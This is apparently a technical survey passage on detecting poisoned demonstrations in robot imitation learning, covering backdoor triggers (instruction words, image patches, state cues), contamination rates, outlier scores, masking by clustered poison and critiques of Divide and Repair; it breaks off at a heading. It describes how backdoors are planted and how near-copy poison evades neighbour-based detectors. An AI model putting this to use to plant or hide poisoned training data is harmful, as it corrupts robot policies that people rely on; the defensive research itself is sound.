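# Unsupervised detection of poisoned trajectories among expert demonstrations

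## What poisoned demonstrations are and how detection is measured

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of someone doing it, instead of from hand-written rules or a hand-written measure of success. Each recording, called a demonstration or trajectory, is a sequence τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), where each s is a state, or the sensors' observation of it, and each a is the action the demonstrator took there. The learner uses many demonstrations to build a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state and is usually a neural network. Because the learner relies only on these recordings, someone who can add or edit a few of them can change what it learns. A poisoned demonstration is one that someone adds or alters for that purpose.

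Suppose a laboratory wants a robot arm to pick up a toy brick and set it down on a marked square. Operators in several places drive the arm by remote control, and each sends in a batch of recordings with camera images, joint positions, motor commands and a written instruction. The laboratory pools the batches and trains one policy on them. Open robotics projects already work much like this. Bühler and Schutera (2026) recorded 400 demonstrations of this task, each 15 seconds long, for *!Imperio, smolVLA*. They also point to a community collection of 481 datasets and about 22,900 demonstrations, in an ecosystem where nothing guarantees that contributors are honest.

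Two families of methods turn such recordings into a policy. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a network to predict, for each recorded state, an action as close as possible to the recorded one. Every pair (s, a) affects the training, whoever supplied it. Small errors add up, because a slightly wrong movement takes the arm to a position that no recording covers, where the next prediction is worse.

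Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function, a numerical score under which the demonstrations look like good behaviour, and then trains a policy to collect that reward. The reward is commonly a weighted sum R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), where φ lists measurable features, such as the gripper's speed or its distance from the brick, and learning means finding the weights w. *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025) studies the weak points of the maximum entropy version. This version adjusts the weights until the trajectories that the model predicts have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations, with poisoned trajectories counted in that average like any others.

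### Clumsy, mistaken and malicious demonstrations

Most bad demonstrations are accidental. A clumsy operator may get the brick onto the square only after two dropped attempts and a long pause. An operator may also put the brick on the wrong square by mistake, or the equipment may be at fault. *RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for unintentional faults like these, including execution mistakes, drifting sensors and camera images out of step with the motor log. Such faults often affect only a few moments of an otherwise successful recording. Training on the filtered data raised average success on real robots from 35.0% to 67.5%, so even a dataset that no attacker has touched can contain many faults for a detector to find.

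A malicious demonstration is one made to mislead the learner, but papers in the field use "adversarial" for both mistakes and malice. In *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, Hussein, Crowe and colleagues apply the word to any structurally wrong demonstration, such as making tea without adding the water. The causes they list include fatigue and ignorance of robotics. They exclude demonstrations that are merely noisy or suboptimal. Dasgupta (2023), in *Divide and Repair*, and Alipanah use the word to imply intent.

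What a detection result shows depends on how the bad demonstrations were made. In the simulated car-on-a-hill task, Hussein and colleagues made theirs by replacing the expert's action with the opposite one at each step. This is a fair test of whether a method detects a demonstration that is wrong throughout. But such demonstrations don't resemble those of a tired person, who makes occasional mistakes, or a careful attacker, who would avoid such conspicuous errors.

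Alipanah also describes the strategic demonstrator, who skews demonstrations towards a private interest but doesn't want the learner to fail. This behaviour falls between error and sabotage. An example would be a contributor who always places the brick so that the arm ends up near his own workbench.

A detector can't measure intent because it has only the recording. An operator who drops a brick because they are tired may produce much the same recording as one who drops it on purpose. Unlike the tired operator, though, a saboteur can find out how the detector works and adjust to avoid detection.

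### What an attacker changes, and to what end

An attacker's crudest option is to contribute whole trajectories that show the wrong behaviour. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, consider openly dangerous recordings trivial to catch by inspection, which is probably true if the dataset is small and somebody watches it. An attacker may instead alter only a stretch of actions inside a good recording. Dasgupta describes this case by the share of trajectories the attacker alters and the share of each altered trajectory that changes, and varies whether the change comes at the beginning, middle or end.

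The third option leaves the actions unchanged and adds a cue to the observations. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) did this in a car-racing game by putting a small patch in the corner of the image. A detector that reads only motor commands cannot detect this poisoning, because every recorded action is still the expert's. The cue need not be visual. *!Imperio, smolVLA* used a word in the written instruction, and *State Backdoor* (2026) places the cue in the robot's state.

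Rathbun and colleagues imagine an attacker that sells remote-control recordings and alters only the video frames, by amounts too small to see. A policy trained directly on those recordings is safe. The harm appears only when the buyer feeds them to a world model, a network that generates synthetic recordings from real ones, and trains a policy on its output.

Attackers also have different goals. Some want the policy to fail in general. Others want a triggered backdoor, which makes the policy behave normally until a chosen cue appears. An attacker targeting inverse reinforcement learning would naturally try to corrupt the inferred reward, because every policy the laboratory later trains on that reward will inherit the error.

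Backdoors are the main reason to inspect the data as well as the finished policy, because ordinary performance tests can miss them. When Bühler and Schutera added 3 poisoned demonstrations to 320 clean ones, the arm still succeeded in about half of its trials on ordinary instructions, the same as without poison, but it never succeeded when the instruction contained the trigger word. A single poisoned demonstration reduced success with the trigger word to 6.7%, though the word itself caused some of that drop, since even the clean policy succeeded only 27.8% of the time when it appeared. In the car-racing game, the poisoned policy averaged a reward of 839, against 841 for the clean one, while the patch produced the attacker's chosen action about 96% of the time.

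### The outlier assumption

Detection without labels assumes that poisoned demonstrations are outliers, meaning that most of the data is honest and the poisoned part differs from it in something the detector measures. *Isolating to Harness* (2025), on anomaly detection in images, explains why this can work even when the training data contains anomalies. Normal patterns are more numerous and recur across samples, so they have more influence on training, and the model learns to reproduce them more reliably than the rare ones. A related condition is that normal data clusters in bounded regions, which *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) calls the concentration assumption.

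Whether honest data is in the majority depends on the contamination rate δ, the share of demonstrations that are poisoned. Adding three poisoned demonstrations to 320 gives a δ of about 0.9%. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) replaced 5 demonstrations out of 500, a δ of 1%, and *State Backdoor* used 10% in its main experiments. Dasgupta's experiments on a simulated moon landing used 30%, 60% and 90%. At 60% and 90%, poisoned trajectories outnumber honest ones, and a method that looks for outliers would, if anything, flag the honest minority. But Dasgupta also found that rewards hardly fell at 30%. The crude edits did serious damage only in large numbers, whereas the backdoors needed about one demonstration in a hundred. It is therefore fairly safe to assume an honest majority against the attacks that matter most, and detection depends mainly on the assumption that poisoned demonstrations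 differ measurably from honest ones.

That assumption can fail. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran three anomaly detectors on crowdsourced text for training language models. In most configurations, they found none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary, relevant question-and-answer pairs. Robot trajectories, unlike text, must obey physics, but a poisoned trajectory need not look strange either. Alipanah's definition of an attack requires the average features of the poisoned trajectories to be within a similarity bound ε of the expert's. A smaller ε hides the attack better but limits the harm it can do.

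Published contamination rates do not always use the same unit. Kalra and colleagues report poisoning 2.31% of the dataset, measured in individual observation-action pairs. If those pairs were spread across many demonstrations, they could affect nearly every one, leaving no clean majority of trajectories to compare against.

### What the detector has to compare with

Detectors also differ in the data they can use. In the hardest setting, which is unsupervised detection in the strict sense, the defender has only an unlabelled mix of honest and poisoned recordings. In an easier setting, the defender also has a clean reference set, a small number of demonstrations known to be honest. The laboratory with the brick, for example, might have its own staff record twenty. In the easiest setting, the defender has labelled examples of attacks and can train a classifier to recognise similar ones.

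The word "unsupervised" does not reliably indicate which setting applies. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that practitioners typically train such detectors on data they assume to be free of anomalies. This amounts to assuming a large clean reference set, and *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework* observes that real data is rarely free of anomalies. *Isolating to Harness* uses "fully unsupervised" for training on contaminated data. Alipanah presents a neural trajectory detector as unsupervised without stating what mix of expert and malicious trajectories it was trained on. Its results would mean different things depending on whether the training data was clean or contaminated.

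Even methods that accept a mixed set often require the user to specify how much of it is bad. Masakuna and colleagues criticize most of the contamination-tolerant detectors they review for this. Their own method is meant to work without that number, but they tested it on security data, not on demonstrations. The weighting method of Hussein and colleagues takes as input the number of demonstrations that the user can trust, which is known exactly in a laboratory experiment but has to be guessed for recordings from a dozen strangers.

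Xu and colleagues' method needs a clean reference set but not the contamination rate. It scores each recording by whether training on it would push the policy in the same direction as clean examples from similar moments of the task. Dasgupta's repair method needs the most: a set of guaranteed clean trajectories, labelled clean and attacked examples to train a classifier, and access to rewards. It uses the rewards to recover harmless trajectories that the classifier rejects for being new.

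### Counting what a detector gets right

Nearly every method produces an anomaly score A(τ), a number saying how unusual a trajectory is under some model of the rest. The user then picks a threshold t, and the method flags every trajectory with A(τ) above t. Suppose the laboratory pools 1,000 recordings, 20 of them poisoned, so that δ is 2%, and the detector gives these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
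|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned demonstrations that the detector flags, here 16/20 or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of honest demonstrations that it flags, here 49/980 or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged demonstrations that are poisoned, here 16/65 or about 25%, so about three out of four demonstrations flagged for manual review are honest. Accuracy is useless here because a detector that flags nothing classifies 98% of the demonstrations correctly.

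Precision depends on the contamination rate as well as on the detector. With D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate,

precision = δD / (δD + (1 − δ)F).

If δ halves to 1% while D and F stay the same, precision falls from 25% to about 14%. Bühler and Schutera cite evidence from language models that a successful attack needs a roughly constant number of poisoned samples, however large the dataset, and leave open whether the same holds for robots. If it does, δ shrinks as the collection grows, and the same detector becomes less precise.

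AUC summarises the score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Because AUC does not depend on δ, a high value can make a detector look better than it is. Xu and colleagues report a mean AUC of 0.883 for telling skilled from poor demonstrations in four simulated tasks, which is a good result for their purpose. At that AUC, about 114 of the 980 honest trajectories in the 1,000 pooled recordings would, on average, look more suspicious than a poisoned one. The poor demonstrations in those tests also came from less skilled operators, who were not trying to avoid detection.

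## Distances and densities between whole trajectories

The oldest way to look for poisoned demonstrations is to measure how far each whole recording lies from the others and flag the distant ones. The tools come from general outlier detection, where every item is a list of numbers of the same length. But demonstrations vary in length, since one operator may move a brick in 12 seconds and another in 18, and what happens at one moment of a recording depends on the moment before. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for salvaging the usable stretches of flawed robot demonstrations, gives these as reasons why standard detectors transfer poorly to imitation learning. A defender therefore has to make the recordings comparable first, and each way of doing so loses some information.

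### Making recordings comparable

The simplest approach reduces a recording to one row of totals:

Φ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

φ lists the same kind of features as in inverse reinforcement learning, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight (with γ = 1, all steps count equally). The distance between two recordings is the Euclidean distance between their rows, ‖Φ(τ) − Φ(τ′)‖. Long recordings have larger totals, so it is usually better to divide each total by the number of steps. It is also usually better to rescale the features so that the one with the largest scale doesn't dominate the distance.

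Totals lose the order of events. If the arm places the brick and then knocks it off the square, the totals may be close to those of a recording where it first knocks the brick and then places it. An attacker who respects Alipanah's similarity bound ε also keeps differences in these features small, which makes poisoned trajectories hard to detect from them.

Dynamic time warping keeps the order. It matches the moments of one recording, x₁ … xₙ, to those of another, y₁ … yₘ, and allows one moment to match several in a row, so that a slow recording can line up with a fast one. The cost of the best match builds up step by step:

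W(i, j) = d(xᵢ, yⱼ) + min{W(i−1, j), W(i, j−1), W(i−1, j−1)}

Here d is the distance between two moments, and the final entry W(n, m) is the distance between the recordings. If one gripper rises through heights of 0, 5 and 0 cm and another through 0, 5, 5, 5 and 0 cm, the distance is zero. The method is meant to ignore such differences in timing, but as a result a dangerous burst of speed along the usual path adds nothing to the distance unless speed is among the recorded quantities. Because the distance is a sum, a hundred moments that are each 1 cm off also add as much as one moment that is a metre off.

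It is also slow. At 30 frames a second, a 15-second recording has 450 frames, so one pair of recordings needs about 200,000 comparisons. A thousand recordings make 499,500 pairs, or roughly 10¹¹ comparisons.

The Fréchet distance matches moments in order too, but keeps only the worst gap:

FD(τ, τ′) = min over α, β of max over t of d(τ(α(t)), τ′(β(t)))

The functions α and β give the position along each path at time t, and neither may decrease. The Fréchet distance is usually pictured as the length of the shortest leash that lets a person and a dog each walk their own path to the end. For recordings sampled at discrete times, it can be computed with the recursion above by taking the larger of d(xᵢ, yⱼ) and the minimum instead of adding them. A brief excursion then affects the distance however long the recording is, but so does a single faulty sensor reading. The distance is also the same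 for a path that strays by 10 cm for a moment and one that is 10 cm off throughout.

Occupancy compares where the demonstrator goes and what they do there. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π),

which adds up, over time, the discounted probability of being in state s and taking action a. As Chen, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Guided Policy Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, note, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so in principle comparing occupancies compares everything about how two demonstrators behave. In practice a defender has one recording, which is a small sample of the policy behind it. With continuous positions and camera images, two honest recordings may never share an exact state, and their overlap is then zero. Grouping similar states into bins fixes this but hides any change smaller than a bin.

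### Turning distances into a score

Given pairwise distances, the most direct anomaly score is the average distance to the k nearest neighbours:

A(τ) = (1/k) Σ d(τ, τ′), summed over the k recordings τ′ closest to τ

Some versions use only the distance to the k-th neighbour. Either way, the method works with any of the distances above and assumes nothing about the shape of the honest data, but it does assume that honest recordings are about equally dense everywhere. An honest operator with an unusual style who contributes only one or two recordings therefore gets a high score.

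The local outlier factor accounts for density that varies across the dataset. It estimates the density around each recording as roughly one divided by the average distance to its neighbours, then divides the neighbours' average density by the recording's own. A score near 1 means the density around the recording is about the same as around its neighbours, and a score well above 1 means it is lower.

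Density is hard to estimate from many measurements at once. For example, in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) used five detectors to filter poisoned training data for two classifiers. The local outlier factor gave the lowest error of the five on spam emails with 54 features, but did worst on images of handwritten digits with 784 features. With 20% poison and the strictest cut-off, the digit classifier's error was 15.5% after filtering by local outlier factor and 7.9% after filtering by distance to the fifth neighbour. A single camera frame from a robot has far more than 784 pixels, so a defender would need to compress it first, for instance with a learned embedding like those neural detectors use.

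Sojib and colleagues used the local outlier factor as a baseline for filtering out demonstrations with honest mistakes, which nobody had tried to hide. It helped a little. In four simulated tasks, it raised average success from 65% without filtering to 68%, while their own method reached 73%. On a real arm that had to put a vegetable in a drawer and close it, it raised success from 15% to 27.5%, while their method reached 70%.

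Both neighbour scores need only a table of distances between recordings. The Mahalanobis distance and the isolation forest need each recording as a row of numbers, so they can use dynamic time warping or Fréchet distances only after those are converted into coordinates.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a row x lies from the average row μ, in units of the spread that the data shows in that direction:

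A(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If fast recordings are always short, a recording that is both fast and long stands out, even if neither its speed nor its length is unusual on its own. However, the score treats the clean data as one oval cloud. If half the operators carry the brick around the left of an obstacle and half around the right, the average path goes through the obstacle, and a poisoned path that does the same gets a very low score. Estimating Σ also requires many recordings. Seven joint angles at 50 moments make 350 features, so with only 320 recordings Σ has no inverse.

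Sojib and colleagues reduce both problems. They apply the formula to compressed features, separately for each stage of the task, and fit μ and Σ only on recordings that an earlier step classified as good. They then average the distance over the moments in each stage. In their coffee-making example, one peak in the distance came when the robot nudged a coffee pod upright, a rare but useful correction. Averaging dilutes short peaks like this one, which helps keep honest corrections from being flagged but would hide a brief malicious change just as well.

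An isolation forest measures density indirectly. It picks a feature at random, picks a random cut between that feature's lowest and highest values, and splits the recordings in two. It repeats this on each side until every recording is alone. Recordings that sit apart from the rest tend to end up alone after few cuts, so their depth h in the resulting tree is small. The score averages the depth over many trees:

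s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

The constant c(n) estimates the expected depth in a binary search tree of n items (*Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest*, 2025), so that scores from datasets of different sizes are comparable.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, worked out when this succeeds. With a single feature and values sorted as x₁ < … < xₙ, the expected depth has an exact formula:

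h(xᵢ) = Σ from j=2 to i of (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) + Σ from j=i+1 to n of (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ)

They prove that a lone anomaly at the edge of the data has the smallest depth if its gap from the rest exceeds U·κ, where U is the largest gap between neighbouring normal values and κ is the ratio of the largest such gap to the smallest. If these gaps ranged from 0.1 to 2 cm, κ would be 20 and the anomaly would have to lie more than 40 cm away for the guarantee to apply, although a much smaller distance may be enough in practice. They also find that the method is less sensitive than nearest neighbours to anomalies in the middle of the data, for example in a gap between two honest styles.

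### When the poison has company

For example, suppose ten clean recordings show the arm carrying the brick straight across the table along parallel lines 0, 1, 2, …, 9 cm from a reference line. A single poisoned recording runs parallel to them at 20 cm, along the table's edge. The Fréchet distance between parallel paths of equal length is the gap between them, so we can describe each path by its distance from the reference line.

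With k = 3, the poisoned path's nearest neighbours are the honest paths at 9, 8 and 7 cm, which are 11, 12 and 13 cm away. Its score is 12, and no honest path scores above 2. Its local outlier factor is 5.2, compared with about 1 for the honest paths, and its Mahalanobis distance is 2.6, compared with at most 1.1. For an isolation forest, the formula gives an expected depth of 1.6 for the poisoned path and at least 3.4 for every honest path. All four scores rank the poisoned path as the most suspicious recording.

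Now the same contributor submits near-copies at 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 cm. The table gives the scores of the original 20 cm path as the copies arrive.

| Poisoned paths | Mean distance to 3 nearest (cm) | Local outlier factor (k = 3) | Mahalanobis distance | Expected isolation depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
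| Honest paths, with four poisoned | 1.3–2.0 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.0–1.2 | 3.4–5.1 |

With four poisoned paths, each one's three nearest neighbours are the other three. The neighbour distance now ranks them as the least suspicious recordings in the dataset, and the local outlier factor can't separate them from honest ones. The Mahalanobis distance still ranks them as the most suspicious, but only by a small margin. They shift the average path from 4.5 cm to 9.0 cm and widen the spread, so the honest path at 9 cm looks typical and the one at 0 cm looks nearly as odd as the poisoned ones. This effect, in which anomalies make each other harder to detect, is called masking.

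Four copies make up 29% of this toy dataset, which is far more than most attackers would control. With 1,000 honest paths spread evenly over the same 9 cm, δ would be 0.4%. The Mahalanobis distance of the copies would be about 5.6, because four paths would barely move the average of a thousand. Their isolation depth would be between 3.4 and 4.1, while no honest path would fall below 8. The local outlier factor would stay at about 1, since it compares each copy only with its three nearest neighbours, which are all copies. The plain neighbour distance would detect copies a millimetre apart, but only because the honest paths would be less than a millimetre apart. Real recordings have many dimensions and are rarely packed so closely.

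Clustered poison is mostly a problem for scores that depend on a handful of neighbours. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) warn in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that a nearest-neighbour filter keeps a distant point if it has a few close neighbours, because such detectors suit anomalies that arise independently. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes the same criticism of filters that assume poison lies far from the clean data. A tired operator's mistakes are more or less independent, but a saboteur's recordings are all made for the same purpose and are likely to resemble each other even if nobody planned the resemblance.

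One partial remedy is a larger k. With k = 5, the original poisoned path in the example scores 4.7 and no honest path scores above 3.0. But k has to be larger than the number of copies, which the defender doesn't know, and a large k also penalises an honest operator who contributed five recordings in an unusual style. A defender can also look for scores that are too low. People don't repeat a movement to within a millimetre, so a neighbour distance of 0.2 is suspicious when everyone else's are at least 1.3. This check stops working once the copies vary as much as honest recordings do.

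Changing the forest also helps with small clusters. Most isolation forests build each tree on a random sample of the data, which *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs* credits with easing both masking and its opposite, swamping, where normal points get flagged. If each tree used 250 of the 1,004 paths, it would contain one of the four copies on average, and that copy would usually be alone. Cortes (2021), in *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests*, shows that choosing features or cuts less uniformly makes clustered outliers easier to find. Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder (2019), in *PIDForest*, attribute masking to measuring density at a fixed radius, within which a tight cluster of anomalies looks dense. Their method scores each point by the emptiest box of any size around it, and it came first on 6 of 12 benchmark datasets. Those datasets were ordinary tables, though, and I know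 of no reason to expect the same ranking on trajectories.

Measuring distances only to a clean reference set removes the problem, because copies that aren't in the reference can't be each other's neighbours. In the example, a path at 20 cm scores 12 against the ten honest paths whether it appears alone or with fifty others. Paudice and colleagues set up their filters this way. On the digit images, 20% poison raised the classifier's error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and filtering brought it down to about 7%. Poison that only changed labels at random was harder to find. With 20% of this poison in the spam data, filtering reduced the error from 18.0% to 14.9%.

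Paudice and colleagues used as much trusted data as training data in their experiments (200 trusted and 200 training emails, and 800 trusted and 800 training images), although they describe the trusted data as a small fraction of the whole. A laboratory with that many clean demonstrations might reasonably train only on those.

### Divide and Repair

*Divide and Repair* applies the same idea to demonstrations and adds a way to keep the good part of a tampered demonstration. Dasgupta starts with a set of clean trajectories and cuts every trajectory, clean or unknown, into two or three equal parts. He compares each part with the clean data using an occupancy measure and the Fréchet distance, and a classifier uses both values to accept or reject the part. The learner then trains a separate policy on each accepted part together with the matching clean data. When the first policy reaches a state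 where its part of the task usually ends, the second takes over from the closest starting state in its training data.

Each of the two numbers is there to cover a gap in the other. Occupancy is high when the unknown trajectory visits the same states and takes the same actions as the clean one, but it drops to zero for a good trajectory that runs close by without ever sharing an exact state. The Fréchet distance stays small in that case. (The printed formula for the occupancy measure doesn't quite match this description. It sums over the states and actions of the clean trajectory, and the unknown one enters only through its length. The code presumably does what the text describes.)

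The method needs clean trajectories, labels and a reward signal, and it derives the labels from the reward. A trajectory counts as acceptable if it earns at least a fraction 1 − ε_p of the best reward, where ε_p is a small tolerance, so the classifier learns to recognise bad results rather than tampering itself. If the classifier rejects a part whose reward is more than 1 − ε_p times that of the clean trajectory, the method still accepts it, to avoid losing correct but unfamiliar demonstrations.

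The test used LunarLander, a computer game that simulates a moon landing. Eight numbers describe the spacecraft's state, and its four possible actions are firing one of three engines or doing nothing. A trained game-playing program produced 1,000 clean trajectories. Dasgupta then made 36 poisoned versions of this set by varying the share of trajectories altered, the share of actions altered, and where the attack occurred. Some attacks altered a continuous run of actions at the beginning, middle or end of a trajectory, while another used the reward to pick scattered places where a change would do the most damage.

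#### How well the classifier works

The classifier combines four standard methods by vote. Dasgupta trained it on 400 trajectories and tested it on 1,000:

| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Halves | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Thirds | 0.71 | 0.81 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The classifier accepted fewer than 10% of adversarial trajectories in every case, and Dasgupta concludes that it is reliable.

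I think these figures support a weaker conclusion. For halves, an accuracy of 0.69 and an F1 of 0.82 can only occur together if almost all the correct decisions were acceptances or almost all were rejections. A classifier that gave every half the same label would get exactly these figures if that label was right 69% of the time. For whole trajectories, the correct decisions are more evenly split between the two kinds, but 25% of all decisions were wrong. Missed attacks account for less than 10% of all decisions, so false alarms must account for more than 15%. Given the F1, the classifier must have rejected at least a quarter of the acceptable trajectories. At a contamination rate of 2%, fewer than one in ten flagged trajectories would then be poisoned, even if the classifier caught every attack.

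#### What the repair recovers

The rewards look much better. Dasgupta tabulates 27 of the 36 settings with trajectories cut in half, and reports that the remaining nine, with attacks in the middle, came out similarly. The 27 fall into three groups:

| Verdict | Settings | Median reward before repair | Median reward after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves accepted | 9 | 265.5 to 274.7 | unchanged |
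| One half rejected | 6 | −49 to 218 | 261 to 277 |
| Both halves rejected | 12 | −549 to −49 | 268.76 in all 12 |

The final reward is always close to that of an unpoisoned learner, so the method kept harmful data out. All 12 settings in the last row end at 268.76, presumably because the learner had only the clean data left. The six settings where the method saved one half and dropped the other average 270.4, so the saved halves added less than two points to what the clean trajectories probably achieved alone. They might add more in a task where clean data is scarce, but we can't tell from this experiment.

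The method accepted both halves only in the nine settings where 30% of the trajectories were poisoned. In these settings, the classifier marked the first half for rejection every time, and the reward check reversed the decision every time. Dasgupta attributes the rejections to the spacecraft's random starting position in each game, which leaves the early parts of even perfect trajectories far apart. When he switched the reward check off, the method discarded 50% of the data cut into halves and between 50% and 90% of the data cut into thirds. The learner's reward changed by only 1–3%, which again suggests that its performance came mostly from the clean set. At the higher poisoning levels, the check played no role.

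These decisions also apply to a whole set at once. As Dasgupta describes the algorithm, it accepts or rejects the first halves of all the unknown trajectories together, then the second halves, and the results tables list one decision per set. At 30% poisoning it accepted the whole set, including the 300 altered trajectories. That did no harm in LunarLander, but it would matter a great deal if those trajectories carried a triggered backdoor.

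Dasgupta acknowledges some of the limits. A person has to choose the clean set, a clever attacker could learn to get past the classifier, and the method assumes that clean trajectories resemble each other. For tasks with several good solutions, he suggests grouping the clean trajectories and comparing each new one with the groups. The reward requirement is harder to meet. A game computes its own score, but for the brick somebody would have to watch each recording or write a program that recognises success, and either way they could do much of the filtering without any distances.

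### Does a worse policy leave a distant trajectory?

Dasgupta offers a theorem to justify using distance. A policy π is worse than π′ if its expected reward is less than 1 − ε_p times that of π′, and two trajectories are divergent if the distance between them exceeds some limit c. According to the theorem, if π is worse than π′, then trajectories sampled from the two policies are divergent. If this held for a useful value of c, a defender could safely accept any trajectory close to the clean data.

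The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the trajectories are not divergent. It then sets c to zero, "without loss of generality". The distance between the two trajectories is then zero, so they pass through identical states. But their rewards differ, so their states or actions must differ at some step, which is the contradiction.

Setting c to zero removes nearly all the generality, leaving only the claim that the two trajectories are not identical. A real detector never uses a limit of zero, because no two honest recordings are identical either. With any larger limit, the statement can be false. If the arm lets go of the brick 1 cm short of the square, the task fails completely, but the Fréchet distance to a successful recording is only 1 cm, whereas the honest paths in the earlier example were up to 9 cm apart.

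Two policies can produce trajectories at zero distance from each other and still differ in expected reward, because expected reward is an average over all possible trajectories and a sample is only one of them. A backdoored policy can do much worse on average than the clean policy if its trigger is common enough, yet still produce an identical trajectory whenever the trigger is absent.

Flagging outliers assumes that a divergent trajectory comes from a worse policy. Dasgupta notes that this doesn't follow, because two trajectories can pass through different states and either may earn more, so he includes a reward check. Chen and colleagues collected trajectories of varying quality in a 100 × 100 maze and scored them with an isolation forest, and the most anomalous trajectories were the best ones. A defender who deleted the most anomalous trajectories would have removed the best demonstrations.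 Chen and colleagues' method makes use of this pattern by rewarding a learner for reaching unfamiliar states.

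## Neural models of normal behaviour

The distance methods compare recordings using measurements that somebody chose in advance. Neural methods train a network to reproduce or predict the recordings, then measure how badly each one fits what the network learned. The network can pick up regularities that nobody thought to list, for example that the gripper slows down before it closes. It can also take in recordings of different lengths and compress camera images, both of which are difficult for the distance methods.

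### From a trained network to a score

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that train together. The encoder compresses a trajectory into a short list of numbers z, called its embedding, and the decoder rebuilds the trajectory from z. Because z has no room for every detail, training favours patterns that many trajectories share, and an unusual trajectory should come back distorted. The anomaly score is the average error:

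A(τ) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖²

Here xₜ is the recorded state and action at step t, x̂ₜ is the decoder's reconstruction of xₜ, and T is the number of steps. For trajectories, the encoder and decoder are often LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one step at a time and keep information from earlier steps.

A network that predicts the next step gives a likelihood instead. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product:

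p(τ) = p(s₀) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here π is the policy, and P gives the probability of the state that follows. The score is −log p(τ), usually divided by T. A laboratory that has trained a behaviour cloning policy already has π, so the cheapest version keeps only that factor:

A(τ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

This score measures whether each action is normal for its state, but not whether the state itself is normal. If a contributor puts the brick in an odd corner of the table before recording and then handles it competently, the score may stay low.

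Averaging over steps can hide a short attack here too. Suppose a recording's score is the mean negative natural log of the probabilities the policy gives its actions. A typical recording of 450 steps, in which every action has a probability of 0.8, scores 0.22. If an attacker replaces ten of those actions with ones that have a probability of 0.01, the score rises to 0.32, which is still below the 0.36 of a hesitant but honest operator whose actions all have a probability of 0.7. Scoring short windows and keeping the highest score would fix this case, since the ten altered steps score 4.6 on their own, but false alarms become more likely when a recording has hundreds of windows.

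A defender can also discard the decoder after training and apply a density score, such as the Mahalanobis distance or an isolation forest, to the embedding.

### The variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder can scatter its embeddings in any way that lets the decoder work, so a large distance between two of them may not mean much. A variational autoencoder (VAE) limits this freedom. Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each dimension of the embedding, and the decoder works from a random draw z from that distribution. Training minimises

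L(τ) = E[−log p(τ | z)] + β · KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I))

The expectation E[−log p(τ | z)] is the reconstruction error, written as a negative log-likelihood. In the penalty that follows it, q(z | τ) is the encoder's distribution and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. Each dimension contributes ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1.

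The weight β sets the penalty for an unusual embedding. If the encoder places a trajectory 3 units from the centre in one dimension, with σ = 1, the divergence is 4.5. This adds 18 to the loss at β = 4 but only 0.45 at β = 0.1. A large β therefore pushes the embeddings closer together and keeps only information that greatly improves the reconstruction, while a small β makes the VAE behave more like an ordinary autoencoder.

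A small β lets an unusual trajectory lie far from the rest, which helps a score based on position, but it also leaves more room to store that trajectory's details, which lowers its reconstruction error and makes it harder to detect by that error. At β = 1, the loss is an upper bound on −log p(τ) and can stand in for a likelihood score, but the bound is not guaranteed when β is below 1.

### A test on adversarial demonstrations

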